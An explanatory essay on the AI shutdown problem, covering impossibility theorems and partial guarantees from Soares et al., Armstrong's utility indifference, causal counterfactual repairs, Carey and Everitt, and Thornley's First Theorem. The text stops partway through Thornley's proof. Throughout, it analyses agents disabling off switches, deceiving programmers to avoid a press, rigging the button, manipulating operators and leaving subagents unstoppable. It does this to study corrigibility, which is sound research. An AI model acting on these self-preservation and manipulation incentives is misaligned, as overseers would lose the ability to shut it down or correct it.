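# Impossibility theorems for the AI shutdown problem and whether formal corrigibility research produced guarantees

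## The shutdown problem and what can be proved about it

The shutdown problem is the task of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, does not try to influence whether they tell it to, and otherwise does its job well. Since 2015, researchers in AI safety and decision theory have studied the problem by modeling an agent with a shutdown button and proving theorems about what the agent will do. Some theorems show that agents meeting a few conditions that seem modest will try to stop people from pressing the button or try to get them to press it. Others guarantee that a particular kind of agent will not try to influence whether the button is pressed. Did a decade of this work mainly yield proofs of what fails, or did it also yield guarantees that someone building an AI system could use?

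### Why almost any goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring somebody a cup of coffee. There is a 10 percent chance that a person switches it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.9. If it first disables the switch, and the delay creates a 1 percent chance that the café has closed, it delivers with probability 0.99. A robot that chooses whatever makes delivery most likely will therefore disable the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this in an often-repeated line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stress in *The Off-Switch Game* that the robot needs no instinct for self-preservation to behave this way. It has a reason to disable the switch even if it is indifferent to its own survival, because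 being switched off would prevent it from delivering the coffee.

The arithmetic barely changes if we replace coffee with curing a disease or winning at chess. This is roughly why Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, including staying in operation. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

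The motive is harmless in a machine that cannot act on it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not represent the possibility of being switched off and cannot prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem arises with agents that understand their situation and can interfere, for example by disabling a switch, copying themselves to another server, or talking someone out of pressing the button.

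The scope of the argument is contested. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices those desires would tend to favour. He found biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping the agent's desires as they are, but he concluded that we should not think the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have many goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. Survival may therefore serve one goal without being the best choice given all of them.

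In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers Gallow by considering a particular goal instead of averaging over goals. If the goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes it less successful, more or less by definition. That seems right for the coffee robot and for most work people would want an agent to do. The argument doesn't answer Thorstad, and Clark concedes that it establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength, which isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. For example, the robot would leave the switch alone if disabling it took an hour and the café closed in ten minutes.

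### Corrigible and shutdownable

The word "corrigible" entered this field with Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They apply it to an agent that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
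3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

They made this standard deliberately demanding. They wanted an agent that never has reasons to resist, rather than one that has them but is held back by barriers. They remark that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, nobody fixes it by adding a cooling element to counter the heating coil. Since they did not know how to formalise the whole standard, they studied a toy model with one crude form of correction, a button that stops the agent. They did not plan to fit buttons to real machines.

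Thornley's narrower 2024 version of the problem is to create an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. His term "shutdownable" is narrower still and means only that an agent shuts down when people want it to.

Without the third clause, an inert object would solve the problem. Thornley worries that if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that are not shutdownable. The ban on causing the button to be pressed matters because people press it when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that wants it pressed has a reason to misbehave. Thorstad drops this ban from his own definition, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

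Thornley's three clauses leave out several requirements in the 2015 list. A shutdownable agent need not repair a broken button, tell anyone about it, or let people rewrite its goals. Most importantly, it need not pass the behaviour on to programs it creates. An agent could obey the button every time while a program that it wrote last week, with no button at all, goes on running the factory. Clause 2 also forbids only lies that affect the button. A complete solution to Thornley's problem would therefore still fall well short of corrigibility, but a negative result for this narrower problem would also be relevant to corrigibility.

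### Preferences, utilities and lotteries

An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and preferences. Thornley notes that it is enough for the coffee robot to act as if it believed and wanted certain things, so we don't have to assume it has a mind.

An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it strictly prefers X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent, as the robot is between two corridors that lead equally reliably to the café. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap between them.

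Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse, but a small improvement can distinguish them. If the robot is indifferent between two corridors and one becomes slightly more reliable, the robot takes that one, because any improvement breaks a tie. A gap can remain after an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) suggests that people may well be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who cannot rank these may still be unable to if a third person learns to read.

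Completeness is the condition that an agent has no such gaps. Transitivity is the condition that if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. The usual defence of Transitivity is that an agent who violates it will pay to trade in a circle and end up where it started, but poorer. The case for Completeness is weaker, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. For economists who treat preference as nothing more than a pattern of choices, Completeness follows from the assumption that the agent always chooses something.

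A utility function assigns a number to each option, higher numbers going to preferred ones. To make the sizes of the numbers mean something, decision theorists use lotteries. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Cardiff the value 1 and Amsterdam 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 3/4. That figure is the ticket's expected utility, the value of each prize times its probability, added up:

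EU = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

An expected utility maximiser chooses the action for which this sum is highest. The coffee robot was one, with a utility of 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this description exactly when they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them. An agent can therefore be an expected utility maximiser without containing a table of utilities, since the description concerns only the pattern of its preferences.

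In work on shutdown, the prizes are trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions from the agent's start to its end. In one trajectory, the robot leaves the kitchen, crosses the hall and hands over the coffee. In another, it leaves the kitchen, someone presses the button in the hall, and it stops. Trajectories are suitable here because they can differ in length. Shutting down early means having a shorter trajectory.

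From here on, a lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. Leaving the switch alone gives the robot a lottery with probability 0.9 on the first trajectory and 0.1 on the second. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A robot convinced that its off switch is disconnected sees nothing to gain by disabling it.

### Four kinds of result

The most limited kind of negative result is a proof that one design fails, which doesn't rule out other designs. Soares and colleagues proved several results of this kind. For example, they showed that an agent that gets a fixed reward for shutting down will try to keep people from pressing the shutdown button if the reward is too low, and try to get them to press it if the reward is too high.

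An impossibility theorem proves that no agent meeting certain stated conditions can also have a stated set of desired properties, so it can cover many designs at once. Thornley's theorems are the leading example. They link general conditions on an agent's preferences to attempts to influence the shutdown button, and they apply to any agent whose preferences meet those conditions, regardless of who built it or how.

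A guarantee is a proof that an agent meeting stated assumptions will behave as desired regarding shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot trying to serve a person's interests, while unsure what they are, never does better by disabling its off switch if the person decides rationally when to use it. Newer guarantees try to allow for imperfect agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims a bound on the probability of a safety violation that holds even when the agent makes small errors in learning its values and in planning.

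Soares and colleagues called the whole shutdown problem "wide-open", and part of it is mundane. For example, it is unclear what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Halting every machine at once could hurt the people nearby, but dismantling the work might keep parts of the agent running for days. Guarantees can also depend on open problems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result presupposes an agent already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and how to build such an agent is unsolved.

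### Reading a conditional

Every impossibility theorem has the form "if A, B and C, then D", where D is something unwelcome. Suppose that a train stops at every village on its line (A), that each stop takes three minutes (B), and that there are forty villages (C). Then the journey takes at least two hours (D). No timetable can avoid this while all three assumptions hold, but the railway can make the journey faster by changing one of them. It can skip villages, shorten the stops or build a shorter line.

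To be shutdownable, an agent must violate at least one of the conditions in Thornley's theorems, but violating one may not be enough. Thornley therefore asks whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate each condition, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first pass, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. He also concludes that we should be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than that it violates at least one of the conditions.

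Clark argues that capable agents have a reason to weaken human control, but his argument assumes that agents have complete preferences. He acknowledges that Thornley's proposed solution, which deliberately gives agents preferential gaps, avoids the conclusion by rejecting this assumption without disputing the inference.

Guarantees, like impossibility theorems, depend on their assumptions. A false assumption in an impossibility theorem removes one reason to worry, though the problem may still exist, whereas people relying on a guarantee with a false assumption lose its protection, possibly without noticing.

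A theorem is therefore durable only if it is true and its assumptions are still relevant to the systems people build. A correct proof stays correct, but the relevance of its assumptions can change with the technology. That relevance is an open question now that leading AI systems get their dispositions from training rather than from a utility function that someone wrote down. Continued citation doesn't settle it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, restates Thornley's theorems and the tension they expose between usefulness and control. This is evidence that people still use the theorems, but not that any deployed system meets their conditions. Thorstad does not dispute the proof of Thornley's first theorem, but he doubts that the theorem describes an agent that has just heard a person ask it to stop and that may take the request as a sign that something is going badly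 wrong.

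## The 2015 theorems: utility functions with a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied a narrow version of the shutdown problem. They assumed that programmers have one utility function for ordinary work and another for shutting down, and asked whether the programmers could combine them so that an agent maximising the result works until someone presses the button, shuts down when someone does, and doesn't interfere with the button in the meantime. They proved six theorems about two ways of combining the functions. Theorems 1, 2 and 6 are negative results, and Theorems 3, 4 and 5 give limited guarantees.

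### Acting before and after the button

In the 2015 model, the agent acts twice. It chooses a first action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then chooses a final action. It has a probability for each observation given each first action, so it can estimate how its first action will affect the chance of a press. It plans backwards, finding the best final action for every combination of first action and observation, and then picking the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will take those best final actions.

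This is about as small as a model of the problem can be. It needs the first action so that the agent has a chance to manipulate someone, and the last so that the agent has something to stop doing.

The programmers supply both utility functions. The normal function, N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want. It may well be wrong, which is why they want a button. The shutdown function, S, ranks outcomes by how well the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume anyone can write S. Given both, they look for a combined function U that meets five desiderata:

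1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

A subagent is any program or machine that the agent sets to work. The fourth desideratum gave Soares and colleagues the most trouble.

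### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. S gives a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. This meets the first desideratum because shutting down is the agent's best option after a press. The problem arises before any press, while the agent can still affect which function will apply.

Taken alone, S represents the same preferences whether it assigns shutdown a utility of 1 or 1,000, as long as it assigns everything else less. Once the programmers combine S with N, the size of c matters, because the agent compares shutting down with whatever it could get from its normal work.

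Suppose that the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that there is a 0.5 chance of a press. The agent could instead spend some effort deceiving the programmers about how well things are going. This costs 1, so the work is worth only 9, but the chance of a press falls to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

Default: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × c) = 5 + 0.5c

Preventing a press: (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × c) = 8.1 + 0.1c

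Deception comes out ahead whenever c is below 7.75. Now suppose that the agent could also alarm the programmers by misbehaving, which again costs 1 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9:

Causing a press: (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × c) = 0.9 + 0.9c

This beats the default whenever c is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25 the agent prefers its default action to both kinds of manipulation.

Theorem 1 generalises the first comparison. Let v be the value of the default action if nobody presses the button, and q the chance that nobody does. A manipulative action costs d and raises that chance by δ. Subtracting the expected utility of the default from that of the manipulation gives

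δ(v − d − c) − qd.

The first term is the gain from the extra chance of doing the work, now worth v − d, instead of receiving c. The second is the loss in cases where nobody was going to press the button anyway. The total is positive, and the agent prefers to manipulate, exactly when

c < v − d − qd/δ.

With the numbers above, the threshold is 10 − 1 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If the manipulation lowers the chance of no press by δ, the difference is δ(c − v + d) − qd, and the agent prefers to cause a press when

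c > v − d + qd/δ,

which here is 10 − 1 + 1.25 = 10.25.

Both thresholds approach v as the cost d goes to zero. If the manipulations shift the probabilities by the same amounts as before, the safe window shrinks like this:

| Cost of manipulating | Agent prefers to prevent a press if c is below | Agent prefers to cause a press if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
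| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |
| approaching 0 | 10 | 10 |

A rough guess at c might be good enough if the agent would lose a lot of utility by manipulating. A very capable agent would presumably lose little, and then only a reward of 10 is safe. Even a large loss doesn't help if the agent can make a press certain. The upper threshold is then exactly 10 regardless of the size of the loss, because the agent only takes the loss when nobody presses.

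*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 results, notes that this reasoning isn't specific to shutdown. A gambler who could win a large prize or a small one will give up a little prize money for sufficiently better odds of winning the large one. This generality makes the two theorems hard to dispute, but they assume that a manipulative action with the right cost and effect is available, and they compare it only with the default. Soares and colleagues also warn that their conditions don't define manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers. That action has a cost and makes them less likely to press the button, but nobody would object to it.

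For the toy model, Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to 10, which makes the reward equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Outside the toy model, the programmers may not know that maximum in advance, and it changes as the agent works. If an agent that starts out indifferent wins the lottery, it then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, whereas a large loss would give it a reason to get them to press it.

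The guide describes a casino version of the problem. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, which switches it for the red one. Before anyone looks at the coin, both boxes are worth $50 on average, so the player has no reason to care about the button. If the player then learns that the coin landed tails, they want the button pressed, and if they learn that it landed heads, they want to prevent that.

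### Indifference as a correction to the utility function

The programmers therefore need a reward that adjusts itself. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed one. It imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who is ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. An AI planning to turn against people would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The person could then destroy it.

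His method works without any understanding of what the AI wants. Take an event X, such as the one that sets off the explosives, and group together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within each group, add a constant to every world in which X happens:

new utility = old utility − (average utility if X happens) + (average utility if X does not happen).

If the explosion worlds in a group have an average utility of 2 and the others average 10, each explosion world gets an extra 8. This raises their average to 10 without changing how the AI ranks them against each other. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising the new utility is indifferent to the probability of X until X is settled.

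He recommended that X be something like a quantum measurement, partly to keep its probability constant and partly because the formula could require dividing zero by zero if the AI became certain how X would turn out. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself would not automatically keep the correction, and might undermine its purpose in other ways.

Soares and colleagues adapted this to the button. Write a for the agent's first action and E for an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Their combined function is

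U = N if nobody presses the button,

U = S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from normal work if nobody pressed the button. The second part subtracts what it expects to get from S after a press. In the earlier example, suppose S assigns 3 to shutting down. After the default action, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so shutting down is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as carrying on. After either manipulation, f is 9 − 3 = 6, and both outcomes are worth 9. The default action is therefore worth more than either manipulation, whatever the chance of a press.

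Theorem 3 guarantees that once the agent sees that someone has pressed the button, it chooses its final action exactly as an agent maximising S would. This holds because f depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to the utility of every available final action and cannot change which is best.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. The expected utility after a press is E[S | press, a] + f(a). Substituting the definition of f cancels the S terms and leaves E[N | no press, a], which is also the expected utility if nobody presses. The two cases have equal value, so their probabilities drop out and

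E[U | a] = E[N | no press, a].

The agent therefore prefers whichever first action scores higher on N in the cases where nobody presses the button. It will not accept any loss in that score to change the chance of a press.

In another of the guide's casino games, a player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red. The player should put all $100 in the red box and has no reason to tamper with the coin, since both boxes will then hold $100.

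Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises N and believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it goes on maximising N. The agent may fully expect a press and still act this way, because the correction gives it the same expected utility whether or not someone presses the button.

This guarantees that the agent obeys the button, does its normal work, and won't accept a loss to manipulate anyone in the way that Theorems 1 and 2 describe. The guarantee depends on someone having written S, and on the agent using its own expectations to apply the correction. With more than one round of acting and observing, the agent would also need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, which Soares and colleagues leave aside.

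### The agent pays nothing to keep subagents shutdownable

Suppose the agent is about to write software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, which would take slightly more time. Under N, the project is worth 9.99 with the code and 10 without it. The shutdown function gives 0 if everything halts after a press and −1,000,000 if the machines keep running.

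If the agent includes the code and the button is pressed, it gets 0 from S plus a correction f of 9.99, for a total of 9.99. If it leaves the code out, it gets −1,000,000 from S, but f rises to 10 + 1,000,000, so the total is 10. The agent therefore leaves the code out, because the correction grows to offset the lower utility of a worse shutdown.

Theorem 6 states generally that the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better by N, however small the margin and however much worse that action is by S if the button is pressed. This follows directly from Theorem 4, since S does not appear in the formula for E[U | a]. In the guide's example, an AI coordinating a fleet of drones would let them fall out of the sky after a press rather than give up anything beforehand to make sure they could land safely.

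Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* finds the same flaw in Armstrong's 2010 proposal and credits the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors. It traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because anything that lowers what the agent can achieve after a press raises the offset by the same amount. Soares and colleagues mention a newer version by Armstrong that avoids the subagent failure but makes agents act as if they had mistaken beliefs, so they take bad gambles.

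A more general difficulty doesn't depend on the formula for f. An agent that maximised only N would leave out the halting code to gain 0.01. Any agent that behaves exactly like it before the button is pressed must do the same, unless N itself assigns value to machines that people can stop. So the fourth desideratum conflicts with a strict reading of the fifth. The programmers have to let the agent sacrifice some of its normal goals to stay shutdownable, and decide how much. There should be a limit, because without one the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

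### The agent rigs the button to avoid bad news

The other failure involves a coin toss. Under N, the agent gets 10 utils (units of utility) if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent judges each option by the value of N in the cases where nobody presses the button. If it watches, the coin lands heads in half of those cases, so the value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 utils. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 10 utils and the agent chooses to build it.

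The coin still comes up tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. But the correction then gives the agent as much utility as it expects when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin comes up heads, which is the good outcome. The agent can do the same with a gamble at far longer odds, arranging its own shutdown in all but the best outcome.

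This violates the third desideratum, and a similar argument shows that it violates the second. If an existing arm would press the button after heads, the agent has a reason to remove the arm. More worryingly, if people tend to shut the agent down when things go well by its own flawed standards, it has a reason to change those people. An agent that can't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things go worse than it expected, so that someone else presses the button.

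Theorem 4 still holds here. It guarantees that the agent won't accept a lower value of N, given no press, in order to influence the button. The arm raises that value from 5 to 10, so the theorem implies that the agent will build it. The 2010 report avoided this kind of case by choosing an event independent of everything before it. But people press a button for reasons, and an agent can connect those reasons to a coin, a lottery or anything else it cares about.

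### What the 2015 paper left unproved

Theorems 1 and 2 apply when the reward for shutdown is fixed and suitable manipulative actions exist. Theorem 6 and the coin example show that one particular correction term violates the second, third and fourth desiderata. Soares and colleagues wrote that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of N and S of the kind they tried would succeed. This is a cautious conjecture, and they did not prove that every combination must fail. Their objections to penalising manipulation, and to making an agent uncertain about its own utility function, are informal arguments rather than theorems.

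"Corrigibility" suggests that reasoning about counterfactuals might stop the agent from rigging the button, but leaves the details to others. The subagent failure seemed harder to repair than the rigging, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to how indifference works. The paper also raises the possibility of giving up utility maximisation, but doesn't identify a replacement.

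### Repairs using counterfactuals

One way to make the agent care about its subagents is to give S a fixed weight. Arbital considers an agent that maximises

0.75 × E[N | no press, a] + 0.25 × E[S | press, a],

whatever the real chance of a press. This agent has a reason to include the halting code, because S now counts. But suppose that an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Among the cases with no press there is now no impact, so the first term rises. The agent behaves as though its commitment had cut the risk from 99 percent to 25.

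Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weight with the agent's own estimate of the chance that the button will be pressed. In the asteroid case, the agent may then have no stable choice, because each plan for using the button changes the estimate that made the plan attractive.

The trouble in both cases comes from conditioning on the press. Learning that nobody pressed the button is evidence about the coin or the asteroid if the agent has connected them. An intervention works differently. A low barometer reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. Statisticians following Judea Pearl write do(no press) for the situation in which something sets the button from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Causal indifference uses interventions in place of evidence, so that the agent maximises

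E[N | do(no press), a] + E[S | do(press), a].

In the coin example, the arm can no longer affect whether the button is pressed, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to build it. On the building site, including the halting code gives 9.99 + 0, while leaving it out gives 10 − 1,000,000, so the agent includes it. Neither term depends on the actual chance of a press. The formula therefore avoids both 2015 failures, at least in the examples that revealed them.

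Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes a way to implement this with a hidden die. Very rarely, the die triggers a mechanism that jams the button, and equally rarely it triggers one that pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility function counts only the rare cases, using N when the button is jammed and S when the mechanism pushes it down. Physical force on the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent gains nothing by pushing or guarding it. When the agent sees the button go down, however, it shuts down, because in the only cases its utility function counts, a lowered button means that S applies.

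Taylor then gave two reasons why the design fails. An agent that ignores nearly everything likely to happen will make bad bets. For instance, it may buy a ticket that pays only if someone pushes the button and the button doesn't move, which almost never happens unless the button is jammed.

The other problem arises when people press the button and nothing happens. They may then try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about doing well by N in exactly those cases, so it has a reason to prevent this resistance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. An agent that interferes only with these backup measures could still meet desiderata two and three, which mention only the button. But it would clearly not be corrigible, since a corrigible agent tolerates attempts to turn it off in general. Taylor was unsure whether any version of indifference avoids both problems.

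In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed similar ideas for agents that learn from rewards. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so it can serve more drinks. They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability, and they propose making the reward depend only on such events.

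In one version, the robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this doesn't suit cases where people want real control over an agent, because the reward depends on an imaginary event. With a shutdown button, pressing the real button might make no difference. In their causal version, the reward for serving a drink counts only if a person has checked the customer's ID, which happens at random about one time in a hundred. The robot can't tell in advance which customers will be checked, so it treats everyone properly. This resembles Taylor's die, except that the rare event is a human inspection. They proved that the robot behaves as intended in this setup, assuming it has a correct model of the world.

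Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the two kinds of indifference into a common framework and asked what each guarantees. They wanted an agent with three properties. It should be obedient, meaning that it and its subagents are certain to shut down on request. It should keep the human vigilant, so that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse for them. It should be cautious, meaning that shutting it down is not expected to leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

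Carey and Everitt proved that causal indifference produces an agent with all three properties if some obedient course of action exists, the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, and the indifferent agent is already cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The proof therefore assumes two of the properties, caution and keeping the human vigilant, and adds obedience. This is still an improvement on the 2015 correction, for which they had to assume that the agent could obey regardless of what it had done beforehand. That assumption rules out the subagent problem instead of solving it. In practice, no machine is certain to shut down, so an agent facing a large penalty for failing to do so might well do the endless checking that Soares and colleagues worried about.

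The assumption about vigilance can fail even in a simple case. Carey and Everitt describe a system that can get more reward by manipulating its operator. As a side effect, the manipulation sometimes causes the operator not to request shutdown when shutdown would be better. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations might similarly cloud a user's judgement, because flattery keeps people talking. Under both kinds of indifference, the system manipulates the operator, whose expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the system had shut down. Indifference removes the system's motive to interfere with a shutdown decision but gives it no reason to keep the operator well informed. Carey and Everitt concluded in 2023 that no existing algorithm made a system accept correction across all plausible toy examples.

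*A shutdown problem proposal*, a later design, divides the agent into two subagents, each of which can veto any action. One plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed and the other as if someone will certainly press it. In the discussion, readers soon raised Taylor's point about bad bets. Another reader worried that the subagent expecting an imminent shutdown might veto an action with a small immediate downside and a benefit that comes much later. The proposer replied that this depends on how the shutdown function scores the outcomes, which is fair, but it leaves a lot of work for whoever writes that function.

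The same discussion includes an unresolved dispute about Koen Holtman's 2019 correction terms. A defender pointed to proofs and a simulation in which the agent does not build a successor that resists shutdown. The proposer suspected that Holtman's agent would build one, for much the same reason as in Theorem 6, but had not found an error in the proof.

These repairs show why Soares and colleagues were sensible to stop at a conjecture. Their counterexamples showed that one formula fails, but a different formula handled both and then had new problems. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* locates the difficulty in expected utility maximisation. People want an agent that never spends resources to cause or prevent a press, but still spends them to get better results whether or not the button is pressed. Those choices suggest a preferential gap, which an expected utility maximiser cannot have.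 Thornley's theorems also concern an agent's preferences rather than any particular correction term.

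## From a preference about shutdown to an attempt to influence it

Thornley's First Theorem starts with an agent that already has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Roughly, if the agent would rather nobody pressed the button, it will try to prevent a press, and if it would rather somebody did, it will try to cause one. Thornley lists the six assumptions that lead from the preference to the attempt, because a designer might be able to break the connection at any of them.

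### Prevent, Leave and Cause

At each time step in the model, the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, people keep full control of the button, and the agent thinks they will press it at the next step with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. An attempt to prevent or cause the button press may fail, though f can be as low as 0 and h as high as 1.

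If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it carries on. Its choice affects only the chances of these two results, not what happens after either one. Tampering therefore doesn't harm the agent's work, which goes exactly as well after Prevent as after Leave. This assumption is unrealistic, and Thornley drops it in his Third Theorem.

The restriction is useful because some ways of making a press of the shutdown button less likely are acceptable. For example, a robot that brings good coffee on time gives people little reason to switch it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) distinguishes avoiding shutdown by satisfying the user, which is fine, from avoiding it by manipulating the user, which counts as resistance. The model excludes the acceptable kind of influence because an agent in a shutdown-influencing state cannot please anyone by working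 better.

Suppose the coffee robot is in the hall and a person has a hand near the button. Let f, g and h be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. U is the lottery the robot expects if nobody presses the button, probably a delivery and possibly a spill. P is what it expects after a press, which is stopping in the hall.

| Action | Chance of a press | What the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 P + 0.9 U |
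| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 P + 0.5 U |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 P + 0.1 U |

If U were worth 1 and P were worth 0, the three actions would be worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an expected utility maximiser would choose Prevent. The First Theorem gives the same result without assigning numbers to U and P, using only the direction of the robot's preference and the six conditions.

### The six conditions

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. A diner who orders fish over chicken, but switches to chicken on hearing that there is also steak, violates this.
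2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose, or simply get, at the next step after each action, and uses those predictions to judge its actions now. Someone who knows they will finish any biscuits they bring home treats buying the packet as eating the packet. The agent only has to think one step ahead, and its predictions can be wrong.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. Suppose that the robot delivers the same coffee at the same minute in two trajectories, but in one of them it first put a hand over the switch. It ranks the two equally. It can still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.
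4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other. Someone who likes red and blue bicycles equally doesn't care whether a raffle has one red ticket, four blue and five blanks, or three red, two blue and five blanks. The prizes can themselves be lotteries.
5. Transitivity: if the robot ranks the north corridor at least as high as the south one, and the south one at least as high as the stairs, it ranks the north corridor at least as high as the stairs.
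6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. Someone who prefers tea to water would take a 60 percent chance of tea over a 40 percent chance, if they get water otherwise.

Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available action.

The theorem covers any agent that meets all six conditions. In a shutdown-influencing state, such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects when the shutdown button isn't pressed to what it expects when the button is pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause.

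### How the proof works

A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, so there are three versions of U and three of P, one for each action. In "U after Prevent" the robot covers the switch and then delivers the coffee. In "U after Leave" it delivers the coffee without touching the switch. The proof first shows that the robot doesn't care about this difference.

The setting is defined so that U after Prevent and U after Leave give the same probabilities to trajectories that match except for that one action. The third condition makes the robot indifferent between each trajectory and its match. The fourth extends this indifference to the whole lotteries, so the robot is indifferent between all three versions of U and between all three versions of P.

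The same reasoning applies to mixtures. Consider a lottery with the odds of Prevent but the trajectories of Leave:

0.1 (P after Leave) + 0.9 (U after Leave).

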